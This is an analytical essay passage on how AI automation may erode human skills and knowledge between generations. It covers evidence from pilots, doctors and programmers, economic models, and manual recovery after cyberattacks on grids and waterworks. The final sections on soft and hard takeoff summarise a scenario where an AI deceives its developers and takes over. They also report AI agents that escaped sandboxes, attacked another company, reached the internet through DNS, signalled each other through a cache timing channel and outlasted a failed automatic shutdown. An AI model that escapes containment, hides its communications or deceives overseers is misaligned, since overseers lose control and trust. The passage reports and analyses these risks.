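In a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which covered many more tasks, performance fell by an average of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. Someone who started in the middle of the group would drop to about the 8th percentile of the group's original scores. As with the pilots, mental tasks suffered more than physical ones. But much of this research tested people who had only recently learned a task, and an operator with twenty years' experience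 would probably forget more slowly. Operators who supervise AI also see the plant every day, which might preserve some of their knowledge.

None of the studies of AI measured how long people need to relearn a skill. The Norwegian trial comes closest, because any loss of skill was too small to detect after the doctors had worked without AI for a while. Psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments of 1885 that people relearn material faster than they first learned it, even when they think they have forgotten it. So a crew of former manual operators should be able to run a plant by hand much sooner than a crew that never has. Tests might not show this difference, because both crews' scores could drop by the same amount.

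How people use AI seems to matter a good deal, but only the studies of teaching tools directly compared different versions of the AI. The patterns among the programmers and the findings on pilots' wandering thoughts are correlations. If the effect is real, employers could preserve skills while still using AI by having people ask it for explanations and solve some problems themselves.

That would take more time, though perhaps not much. The programmers who delegated everything finished in 19.5 minutes, and those who asked only about concepts took 22. Although everyone in that experiment had been told to work as fast as possible, half of the AI users still worked in ways associated with high scores. A company that sets a target of doubling output, like the one He and colleagues studied, puts more pressure on its staff than a one-hour experiment does. Over a year, many small savings like those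 two and a half minutes might well determine how they work.

### Skills that people may not need

Losing a skill may do no harm if nobody needs it again. The 747 pilots had become poor at navigating by radio beacon, but this matters only if the flight computer and its backups fail, and most passengers would rather the pilots spent their training hours practising how to handle a stall.

In colonoscopy, the benefit of AI can be weighed against the loss of unaided skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose the Polish doctors, who found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had AI, would now find them in 36.5% with it and 22.4% without it. Patients as a whole would then be better off as long as doctors used AI in at least 43% of examinations. But many studies of routine practice have found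 no such gain from AI, and if it adds nothing, any decline in unaided skill leaves patients worse off with no benefit to offset it.

A hospital whose AI breaks down can postpone some examinations until the next day, but a grid operator can't postpone the evening's demand for electricity. A skill she needs once in ten years may therefore still be worth keeping.

These studies show that individuals can get worse at unaided work, or fail to learn it, while their results with AI look fine. They tested pilots, doctors, programmers and students, not the operators of power stations or waterworks, and they don't show a whole workforce losing the ability to run anything. The Polish doctors still found adenomas in more than a fifth of their patients on days without AI, and the pilots could still fly the plane. A society may also keep its working understanding even if the average person's skill falls,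 because it can call on people who kept in practice or remember more than the rest.

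## How a profession loses knowledge between generations

The specialists who stay in practice will eventually retire, so a profession keeps its knowledge only if it trains successors. Beginners usually learn by doing simple work next to experts. A junior engineer at a power station might spend her first years taking readings, checking calculations and planning which valves to close before a repair. This work gives her employer cheap labour and lets her see how her colleagues deal with a turbine that vibrates for no obvious reason.

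Much of what she learns this way is tacit. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that an apprentice who watches a master picks up even rules the master doesn't know he is following. But employers pay for this education largely because they need the simple work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, they lose their main reason to hire a beginner, even though they may need an expert in twenty years.

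### A shortage that takes decades to appear

In a profession of 1,000 specialists who each work for 40 years, about 25 people retire and 25 join every year. If AI takes over half of the beginners' work and employers hire an average of only 12.5 people a year, the profession shrinks to 875 members after ten years, 750 after twenty and 500 after forty.

For the first decade, this could look like progress. About 86% of the remaining specialists would have at least ten years' experience, up from 75%, and with AI doing the simple work, they could probably keep up with demand.

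The shortage is also slow to repair. If employers notice it after twenty years and go back to hiring 25 people a year, the profession stays at 750 people for another twenty years, because 25 people hired before the cut still retire each year. It returns to 1,000 only in year 60. Hiring 50 a year would close the gap in ten years, but at the start there would be one new beginner for every 15 specialists, instead of one for every 40.

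Five hundred good engineers may be enough to preserve a profession's knowledge, and employers can also recruit abroad or persuade people to retire later. The risk of losing knowledge is greatest in small specialities. If each retiring expert has a 50% chance of being replaced, a speciality with ten experts has about a 0.1% chance of disappearing, but one with two experts has a 25% chance.

### Ide's model

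A profession can suffer even if every beginner still finds a job, as the economist Enrique Ide shows with a formal model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025). In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and a novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert she worked for. Each expert can run one project, which takes several novices. Novices accept lower pay to work for better experts, so the best experts hire them all and the rest have no one to work with.

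In a profession with 600 experts and 600 novices, where each project has one expert and three novices, the best 200 experts train all the novices. If a machine then replaces one novice in each project, those experts train only 400 novices, and the other 200 go to the experts ranked 201 to 300. Nobody has lost a job, but a third of the novices now have a worse teacher, and they will pass on less when they become teachers.

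In the long run, output in the model grows each period by a factor of *n*^θ, where *n* is the number of novices per project and θ, between 0 and 1, is larger when exceptional experts are more common. In the case Ide plots, θ is 0.5 and automation cuts *n* from 1.7 to 1.2. Output jumps by 68% at once, because machines do the routine tasks better and more experts can run projects. But growth falls from about 30% a period to about 10%. After three periods the gain is gone, and after four, output is about 16% lower than it would have been without the automation. Ide chose these numbers as an illustration, so they can't be used to predict how soon a real profession would lose the gain.

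A novice should be willing to pay a lot to learn from the best expert. In the model, though, she has no savings and can't borrow, because a bank can't inspect or repossess knowledge. She can offer only her labour, for a wage that can't fall below zero, and automation makes that labour less useful. The best experts therefore replace novices without accounting for the full value those novices would have had later. This wage floor is the assumption that allows automation to leave society worse off overall, but only if people give enough weight to the future.

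The slower growth depends on a different assumption, that an expert can run only one project. When Ide lets experts run more projects in the time that machines save them, the best experts may teach more novices, and growth can speed up. Automating tasks that teach novices nothing also does no harm.

Even in the bad case, experts in the model keep improving, though more slowly, as long as each project takes more than one novice. They stop improving if each project takes only one, and if the average falls below one, some novices find no teacher. The model therefore gives more support to the claim that automation could slow progress than to the claim that people will forget how to do what they already can, such as run a power station.

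### The knowledge-collapse model

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how people could lose their shared knowledge altogether. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Good decisions require both, and in the paper's model, knowing the symptoms doesn't help a doctor who doesn't understand the disease.

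People who work to understand a problem of their own also add a little to general knowledge. For example, an engineer who tracks down an odd software fault to fix her own system may post the explanation online, though she gets almost nothing for helping others.

In this model, AI gives good advice on individual cases but adds no general knowledge. People sensibly put less effort into studying their own cases, and their decisions improve at first. But they also add less to general knowledge, which shrinks as the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date. With less general knowledge, studying one's own case is less useful, so people put even less effort into it.

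If *X* is the stock of general knowledge and *L* is what people add in one period, the next period's stock *X*′ follows from

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *L*) + *s*

where *s* measures how fast the world changes. With *s* at 0.05, adding 10 units a period keeps the stock at 10. If people halve their contribution to 5 and keep it there, the stock settles at about 7.8. So halving the effort costs only 22% of the knowledge, and a collapse requires people to keep cutting their effort as knowledge shrinks.

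How much they cut their effort depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly effort responds to its reward. At an elasticity of 1, a 10% smaller reward reduces effort by 10%, while at 5 it reduces effort by about 41%. If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge settles at a positive level, though more accurate AI lowers that level. Above 4, general knowledge falls towards zero in any society that starts with too little of it, and in every society once AI advice passes a certain accuracy.

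As *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out, nobody has measured this elasticity. The elasticity is probably lower in professions with compulsory training. Acemoglu and colleagues give medicine as an example, and the same should apply to licensed reactor operators, who can't study less and keep their jobs.

The critique also disputes the assumption that AI adds no general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add some in their model, society can still end up with little knowledge, but no longer with none. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts suggest that AI can already add general knowledge in at least one field, although people would still have to learn it. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people, who could preserve knowledge and pass it on.

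Some evidence supports the first step of the mechanism. Public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25% as people turned to AI for help. But programmers who share less in public don't necessarily know less as a group.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest making AI's advice on individual cases less accurate, so that people keep learning. The critique calls this politically infeasible, and it's hard to imagine a hospital agreeing to worse advice for today's patients. Both papers favour better ways of pooling what people discover, because better pooling raises welfare in the model at any elasticity.

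### Entry-level jobs so far

If AI is already blocking the route from beginner to expert, the first sign should be weaker hiring of young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers each month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

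The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job loss across the economy. Employment of young people fell mainly because employers hired fewer of them, and less because of dismissals. The declines were mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

If the gap meant that entry had permanently fallen by the same amount, the profession of 1,000 would still have about 950 members after ten years and 810 after forty. The fall would be a serious loss of opportunity for young people, but it wouldn't by itself wipe out a large profession's knowledge.

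It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. Some of the difference between occupations predates ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data, which over-represent large firms.

Google economists blamed high interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), but the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. Remote work is another possible cause, because people can do many of the exposed jobs from home, where it is harder to train them. Emanuel and others, whom Ide cites, found that young software engineers got more feedback and later wrote better code when they worked near experienced colleagues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this explanation, partly with data on remote work from Lambert and Schindler, and the gap remained, though remote work could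 still explain some of it.

Other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. But Ide also cites a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that chatbots had spread widely with little effect on earnings, and an American study by Johnston and Makridis, which found that younger workers gained jobs and pay.

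Ide's mechanism depends on who trains young workers, but he knows of no systematic evidence on how AI has changed that. He has only anecdotes about graduates going to smaller firms that previously struggled to hire them. The exposed occupations in the payroll data include software development and customer service, so the figures are weak evidence about power station operators.

### Fogbank

Even without AI, the United States lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a classified material essential to the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine missiles. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. When the government decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads, it needed more Fogbank. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, the agency in charge had kept few records of the process, and almost all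 the staff who knew it had retired or left.

Engineers built a new facility to match the old one, but the Fogbank it produced wasn't good enough. According to a 2009 article in *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original raw material had contained a chemical that left an impurity in the product, and Fogbank needed a little of that impurity. Modern purification removed the chemical. The original workers had never known that the chemical mattered, and their specifications set only a maximum for it.

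The engineers got production working in 2008 by changing several parts of the process at once, and only found the cause of the problem afterwards. According to the Government Accountability Office, the problem cost the programme nearly $70 million and delayed it by a year.

Retired workers could have answered many of the engineers' questions, but they couldn't have told them about the impurity, because continuous production had preserved that part of the process without anybody understanding it. Fogbank also shows that people can recover lost knowledge if they have enough money and time. The government had the money, and it had time because the existing warheads stayed in service while it worked out what had gone wrong.

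In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that people could lose a whole technology between generations. Their article *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* drew on interviews with designers at American weapons laboratories, who relied on judgment developed through tests and years of work with colleagues. They reasoned that if a generation stopped designing and testing weapons, that judgment could disappear even if the documents survived. People could build the weapons again, but doing so would be more like inventing them than copying them.

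Their evidence included how long it took other countries to build the bomb. The Soviet Union needed about four years, even with detailed information from spies in the American project, while the Americans had taken about three. This shows that having someone else's plans doesn't make the work quick, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, because a shortage of uranium explains part of the Soviet delay.

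### A chip industry without its workers

In Cotra and Lee's interview about self-sufficient AI, Lee imagined that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

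Cotra replied that automating this work is profitable, so companies will already have trained AI on the workers' know-how. She added that AI may also learn well enough to work out the rest from textbooks and experiments, doing the job badly at first and then improving.

Those are reasonable answers to whether AI could run the factories without people, but they are less reassuring about whether people could run the factories without AI. An AI system that had learned the right settings by trial and error might store them only as numerical weights that nobody can read. Its owner would also have less reason to train a successor for each technician who retired. If the workers left over 40 years instead of all at once, the factories would keep running, and people might not notice the knowledge disappearing.

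### Nobody has ever understood a whole economy

People have always depended on things they couldn't make themselves. In his 1958 essay *I, Pencil*, Leonard Read observed that no single person knows how to make even a pencil, because making one takes loggers, graphite miners, chemists and many others. The economy works anyway, since each of them needs to know only a small part of the process. One could argue that AI just adds more parts that most people don't understand.

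Until now, though, there has usually been someone to ask. A pencil company can call its paint supplier if the paint starts to peel, and the supplier's chemist can call the firm that makes the resin. Eventually they reach someone who can explain the problem or knows enough to investigate it. Fogbank was so troublesome because nobody its makers could ask knew the answer.

As AI takes over more of the work, more of these enquiries will end with an AI system. Usually that will be an improvement, because the answer will come at once. It becomes a problem when the AI is wrong or unavailable, or when its owner won't let it answer, and no person is left to ask.

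### Can AI keep the knowledge for people?

AI could preserve more of a profession's knowledge than any earlier archive. It could record thousands of repairs and answer a beginner's questions at any hour. Ide suggests that it might encode tacit knowledge and let novices learn from far more examples than one mentor could show them. If such a system had recorded the composition of every batch of raw material at Y-12 in the 1980s, engineers could probably have found the missing impurity much sooner.

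An archive like that helps only if it is accurate. An AI system trained on the written Fogbank specifications would probably have recommended the purest possible raw material. Relying on one system for everything could also lose local knowledge. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds in a theoretical model that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one worsens learning about at least one subject. A global system might, for example, get the quirks of one old pumping station wrong.

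People also need to be able to use the archive in an emergency. If they have to run the grid by hand because a cyberattack has disabled the AI, they can't ask the AI for instructions. Keeping a separate copy of the AI at each plant, on a computer with its own power supply, would solve much of this fairly cheaply, unless a fault or attack affected every copy.

Even a reliable archive doesn't give people working understanding until they learn from it. AI can teach without doing harm, as the tutor in the Turkish school experiment did, but somebody has to pay for the trainees' time. A beginner who spends five years learning to run a plant may produce nothing that the AI couldn't produce more cheaply, which is why her employer stopped hiring beginners. If better tutors cut the training to one year, maintaining a supply of qualified people would cost a fifth as much in trainee salaries, and a regulator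 might find it much easier to require it.

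## Going back to manual operation

If the AI that runs a plant fails, the people there have to run it themselves. The last claim in the chain is that they won't be able to learn how before the damage becomes severe. In several cyberattacks since 2015, crews lost the computers they relied on, and many restored service or kept it going by hand. But those crews were replacing conventional automation, which leaves more of the thinking to people than AI might. Their success is therefore better evidence about today's plants than about plants that AI has run for decades.

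Machines usually still do some of the work in manual operation. A plant that loses its AI may still have ordinary controllers, while people choose the targets and deal with faults.

### What manual fallback requires

Going back to manual operation requires equipment that people can work by hand, enough people qualified to do it, current information about the system, and time to act before serious damage occurs. Suppose a pump's controller fails at a small town's waterworks. The operator drives to the pumping station and switches the pump to local control. A gauge on the wall shows how full the water tower is. The tower holds twelve hours' supply, so she can get there long before the taps run dry.

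The town could lose any one of these advantages and keep the others. If it buys a pump that accepts commands only over the network, the operator's skill is useless. If she retires and a contractor monitors the pump from another city, the switch is still on the wall but nobody nearby knows the procedure. If a new gauge sends its readings only to the computer, she can start the pump but can't tell when to stop it. If the town builds a smaller tower that holds half an hour's supply, the water may run out before she arrives. Each change might save money, and only her retirement would show up in a count of qualified operators.

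Even skilled crews can lack accurate information about what is happening in their plant. On 29 December 2025, hackers disabled controllers at a Polish plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people, stopping a turbine and the water treatment system. According to the Greek news site iefimerida, the failure was at first blamed on a maintenance crew working there at the time. Attackers can also falsify what operators see. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a federal warning about intruders who altered operators' displays and disabled alarms and shutdown logic.

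The time available varies even more. An aluminium smelter has a few hours without power before the metal in its cells starts to solidify. Small power stations that start up when demand is high have much less time. "Things happen fast, there is no buffer," a security specialist said in ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses*.

### Ninety people and 300 substations

A substation connects power lines, and its circuit breakers switch them on and off. Suppose a grid company has 300 unstaffed substations and 90 people qualified to work one by hand. It sends two people to each site for safety, so it can staff 45 substations at once, or 15% of them. That is enough if a fault disables 20 substations, but a fault that disables all 300 would leave 255 without staff.

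If the sites need people around the clock, the company couldn't staff even 45. With 12-hour shifts, it could staff only 22, or 15 if it couldn't reach a third of its people.

But suppose each crew can leave once it has switched a substation back on. If a visit takes two hours, including the drive, 45 crews could get to all 300 substations in about 14 hours. So 90 people might be enough or far too few, depending on whether the equipment runs by itself after a restart.

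A drill at five substations wouldn't reveal this limit. The company would have to estimate how many sites could fail together, and shared software makes that number larger. *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, 2026) describes one attack that disrupted refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets. Sending two technicians to every shop at once would have taken about 1,400 people. If one AI model ran all 300 substations, a bad update could disrupt them all at once without any attacker.

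### Ukraine, December 2015

SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reconstructs the first cyberattack publicly acknowledged to have caused a power cut. SANS trains cybersecurity specialists, and E-ISAC shares information about threats among North American electricity companies.

The attackers got into three regional power companies by emailing infected Office documents to staff. They spent more than six months in the networks, stealing passwords and learning how each company's control software worked. On the afternoon of 23 December they struck all three within half an hour. They locked the operators out of their workstations and used the control software to open breakers in at least 27 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power.

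The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers and corrupted the devices that carry commands to the substations, so dispatchers couldn't close the breakers remotely even from a working computer. They flooded at least one call centre with thousands of calls.

The companies instead sent field staff to the substations to switch them to manual mode and close the breakers by hand, and all customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS.

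The recovery worked because the breakers still had manual controls and the companies still had crews who could use them. Staff on site could also see the equipment without the control room's screens. The attack was also fairly small. Sending two people to each of the 27 substations would take 54 people, which even the imaginary company with 90 people could have managed.

The companies were still running their networks under constraints two months after they restored power. SANS warned that utilities relying more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems manually.

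Ukrainian crews could probably still restore power by hand. In December 2016, after another cyberattack cut power to part of Kyiv, operators at the national grid company did so in little more than an hour. Crews across the country have had constant practice since 2022 because Russia has repeatedly bombed the grid. But the war has also destroyed equipment and taken workers away, so it's hard to tell from outside whether the same three companies could staff that many substations in one afternoon.

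### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

Norsk Hydro, one of the world's largest aluminium companies, lost most of its computer systems to ransomware, software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. Briggs (2019) describes the attack in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, written for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery. By 4 a.m. in Oslo, production lines had stopped at some of the company's 170 plants, and others were switching to manual operation.

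How well a plant coped depended on what it made. BTW Media reports that Hydro's Norwegian smelters and its remelting plants kept running with more manual work. Plants that press or roll aluminium into products stopped temporarily because they had lost the connection to their production systems. The smelters had to keep their potlines, the rows of cells that hold molten aluminium, running 24 hours a day, and Security Affairs reports that they did this in manual mode.

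Hydro's workers used pen and paper, and former employees who knew the older processes came back to help, according to BTW Media. Hydro's finance chief said most plants were working normally using old manual methods, Computer Weekly reported. The company refused to pay the ransom and rebuilt its systems at an estimated cost of $50 million to $70 million, according to IMD's *Northmen vs. pirates*.

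Hydro could return to older methods because its plants had once used them and some of the people who had worked that way were still alive and willing to help. A factory that AI had designed and run from the first day would have no older methods to return to and no retired staff to call. The attack hit Hydro's computer network but not the basic controllers on its machines. The company might have had much more trouble if it had lost those too.

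Someone who retired from Hydro at 65 in 2019 would now be about 72, so the company can rely less on that generation. But the attack made younger employees work by hand, and some of them could pass on what they learned for another twenty years. The plants that had to stop in 2019 would probably stop again in a similar attack unless Hydro has given them a way to work without their production systems.

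### American waterworks, July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, hackers attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, targeting the small computers that run pumps, wells and water towers. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the well and treatment plant shut down, and staff needed roughly 90 minutes to bring the plant back under manual control, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems*. Plymouth disconnected the equipment at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations and ran them by hand. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that most of the affected utilities kept operating manually and that the water stayed safe.

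Utilities elsewhere had more trouble. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026) quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as saying that attacks had led to "boil water notices and sustained manual operations". Attackers changed passwords and network addresses so that operators couldn't get back in. According to Mondaq, the FBI also reported flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

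This is the best recent evidence that falling back to manual operation still works, and it comes from many places at once. But the United States has about 152,000 public water systems (Homeland Security Newswire, *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems*, 2026), so the attackers targeted roughly one in 1,500. Many of these utilities have few staff because remote connections let one employee watch several distant pumps. A wider attack could therefore leave them with nobody to lend to their neighbours.

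After the attacks, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency urged utilities to keep the ability to operate manually (Turan, 2026, *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota*). Other industries have had longer to turn such advice into rules.

### Pilots and reactor operators

In 2013 America's Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency didn't know how often airline pilots did so and had no adequate way to assess their manual skills. Since 2019 the agency has required airline pilots to practise both flying by hand with false airspeed readings and recovering from stalls. The Air France crew faced false readings and a stall in 2009.

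The effect of that rule is hard to measure, because such accidents were already rare. Training can also fail to carry over to new situations, as the simulator tests by Casner and colleagues suggested.

American reactor operators face much stricter requirements. They need a federal licence, and to keep it active they have to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. They take an operating test every year and a written examination every two years. Much of their training takes place in a simulator that copies their own control room, so they can practise responding to accidents that would be too dangerous to stage in a real reactor.

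Unplanned reactor shutdowns in the United States fell from several per reactor a year in the early 1980s to fewer than one. Better equipment and maintenance explain part of the drop, and there is no comparable industry without licensing to show how much licensing contributed. Still, the nuclear rules require operators to show current ability, which a diploma or twenty years' experience can't guarantee. If AI took over a control room, operators could meet the shift requirement just by watching, but they would still have to pass the tests.

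### Navigating by the stars

Celestial navigation means working out a ship's position from the height of the sun or stars above the horizon. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching it in the late 1990s because satellite navigation was far easier and more accurate. The Navy began teaching it to ship navigators again in 2011, and the academy did the same in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or destroy the satellites.

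This is a rare case of an organisation relearning a skill while the machine that replaced it still worked well. The Navy could do so easily because the knowledge had survived elsewhere, for instance among merchant officers, who had kept learning it for their licences. The academy's new course lasted only about three hours, which is enough to explain the method but hardly enough to make someone good at it on a moving ship. The Navy also hasn't shown publicly how well its officers would navigate without satellite positioning for a month.

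### Rules for AI in plants

In December 2025, agencies from seven countries, led by those of the United States and Australia, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. They ask owners to ensure that every process involving AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control, and to limit how far AI controls equipment without a person involved.

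The advice includes teaching staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or the sound of a machine. Owners should ask suppliers whether a product can work without a constant connection to the supplier's computers, and agree with them on when operators may switch off its AI features. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace an AI system.

These steps would preserve equipment and information as well as skill. But the guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't set a minimum crew size or how often people should practise running the plant by hand. A company could claim to follow much of it by keeping one manual switch and the phone number of one retired expert. The guidance is also too new for anyone to know whether it changes what companies do.

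The oversight rules for safety components mentioned earlier, in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, will be binding. The people overseeing the AI must be able to override or stop it, understand its limits and avoid trusting it automatically. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed them. For critical infrastructure they now start on 2 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of their effect.

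An electricity company could meet the requirement for a way to stop the AI by installing a button that shuts it down but causes a blackout. An AI system that schedules power stations to save money might not count as a safety component, even if the grid had come to depend on it.

### What practice costs

To staff all 300 substations at once, the imaginary grid company would need 600 people, or 510 more than it has. Hiring those 510 full-time at $100,000 each would cost $51 million a year. The company could instead train 510 line workers, electricians and recent retirees for a week each year, at $3,000 a person, or about $1.5 million a year.

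Suppose such a reserve would halve the damage from a $300 million outage, saving $150 million. The part-time reserve pays for itself if the chance of such an outage is at least 1% a year, while the full-time staff would pay for themselves only if it were at least 34%. But if the company bears only $50 million of the damage, as in the earlier example, then at a 1% risk the reserve saves it just $250,000 a year on average. The company probably won't spend $1.5 million a year on the reserve unless a regulator requires it.

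A week a year may be enough to learn to close breakers safely, but probably not to run a chemical plant. Chemical plant operators could instead take turns running the real process. If the ENEOS plant in Yokkaichi had four crews and each ran the column by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, the column would be under manual control for about 4% of the year, and the company would lose about 4% of the steam that its AI controller saves. That loss seems small compared with the benefit of having operators who have recently run the column themselves.

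Spare equipment can sometimes make up for a lack of spare people. In July 2026 a suspected Iranian cyberattack put a small British power plant out of action for four days, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). Other plants could cover for it, so the country's electricity supply wasn't noticeably affected. Spare capacity helps less if the same fault affects every plant.

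### When people are the greater risk

Some engineers would object that people cause many of the emergencies they are supposed to fix. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor began losing water. Pumps automatically started replacing it, but the operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water and cut the flow. Part of the core melted. The reactor would probably have survived if they had left the pumps alone.

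Practice can be dangerous too. In 1967 a Delta Air Lines jet crashed near the New Orleans airport while its crew was practising a landing with two of the four engines at idle. The crash killed 19 people, most of them on the ground. Simulators have since removed most of that risk for pilots, but few waterworks have a realistic simulator.

The objection is convincing when someone has to act within seconds, or when the machine follows a simple rule that engineers have tested thoroughly. It is much weaker when the machine has already failed and people have to restart the plant. German reactor rules allow for both situations. They require the safety systems to handle the first 30 minutes of an accident without human help, after which operators may have to act. A company can likewise keep a crew who can run its plant by hand, without letting them interfere whenever they feel uneasy.

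The objection also becomes more convincing as people lose practice. Operators who rarely take control will get worse at it, and their interventions will often cause harm. A company could then point to that record and reasonably remove the manual controls. Amazon's Zoox robotaxis already have no steering wheel. A broken taxi can wait at the side of the road for a tow truck, but a power grid without manual controls would stay down until someone repaired the software.

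## Whether a soft takeoff is safer than a hard one

The crews in Ukraine and Minnesota could restore service by hand because they had a few hours to do it. A soft takeoff might similarly give a whole society years to notice that something was going wrong and try out repairs, whereas the first serious mistake in a hard takeoff could leave no chance to recover. On the other hand, people would still know how to run their power stations after a takeoff of six months, but they might lose that knowledge during a slower one.

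### A fast scenario

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known story of a fast takeoff. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its research. It has a system that programs better than any person by March 2027, one that does AI research better than any person by September, and superintelligence around the end of the year.

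People do get a warning in the autumn, when OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, has been deceiving them. A small committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to stop using it, with a Chinese rival about two months behind. In one of the story's two endings, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it cuts Agent-4 off, the company builds safer systems whose reasoning people can read, and humanity survives.

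In the story, about seven months pass between the arrival of the superhuman programmer and the committee's decision, which is too little time for plant operators to retire or forget their work. Even in the fatal ending, the AI systems need a couple of years after reaching superintelligence to build a robot economy that can run without people. People could use that time to resist, but they have come to trust the AI.

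| | Soft takeoff | Hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Years, but perhaps no single event that everyone notices | Months or less, and perhaps only inside one company |
| Chances to correct | Many at first, fewer as people come to depend on the systems | One or two |
| Number of actors | Many firms and states, none of which can stop the process alone | One project or a few |
| What people still understand at the decisive moment | Possibly little of the infrastructure they live on | Little of the newest AI, but nearly all of their infrastructure |
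| Reversibility | Easy early on, then slower and more expensive each year | Easy until the AI can resist, then perhaps impossible |
| Precautions that help | Practised crews, manual controls, spare capacity, rules that bind all competitors | Secure laboratories, close monitoring, someone with the authority to stop a training run at once |

### The pauses of 2026

The main argument that a soft takeoff is safer than a hard one is that slow change gives people warnings and they act on them. AI companies had several warnings between July and September 2026.

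In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a "sandbox", a closed testing environment, and hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restarted them one by one under new controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release.

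A second reason for caution was early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. According to its later post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August.

The new controls failed within about a month. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent that should have had no internet access found a way to question a public chatbot. It sent its questions through a DNS resolver, the service that looks up website addresses. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. That was about two hours past the limit OpenAI had set in August,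 when it said its staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

This time OpenAI halted both training and internal use of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. Some also sent each other messages by changing the contents of a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains frontier models without internet access, using stored copies of web pages.

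Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

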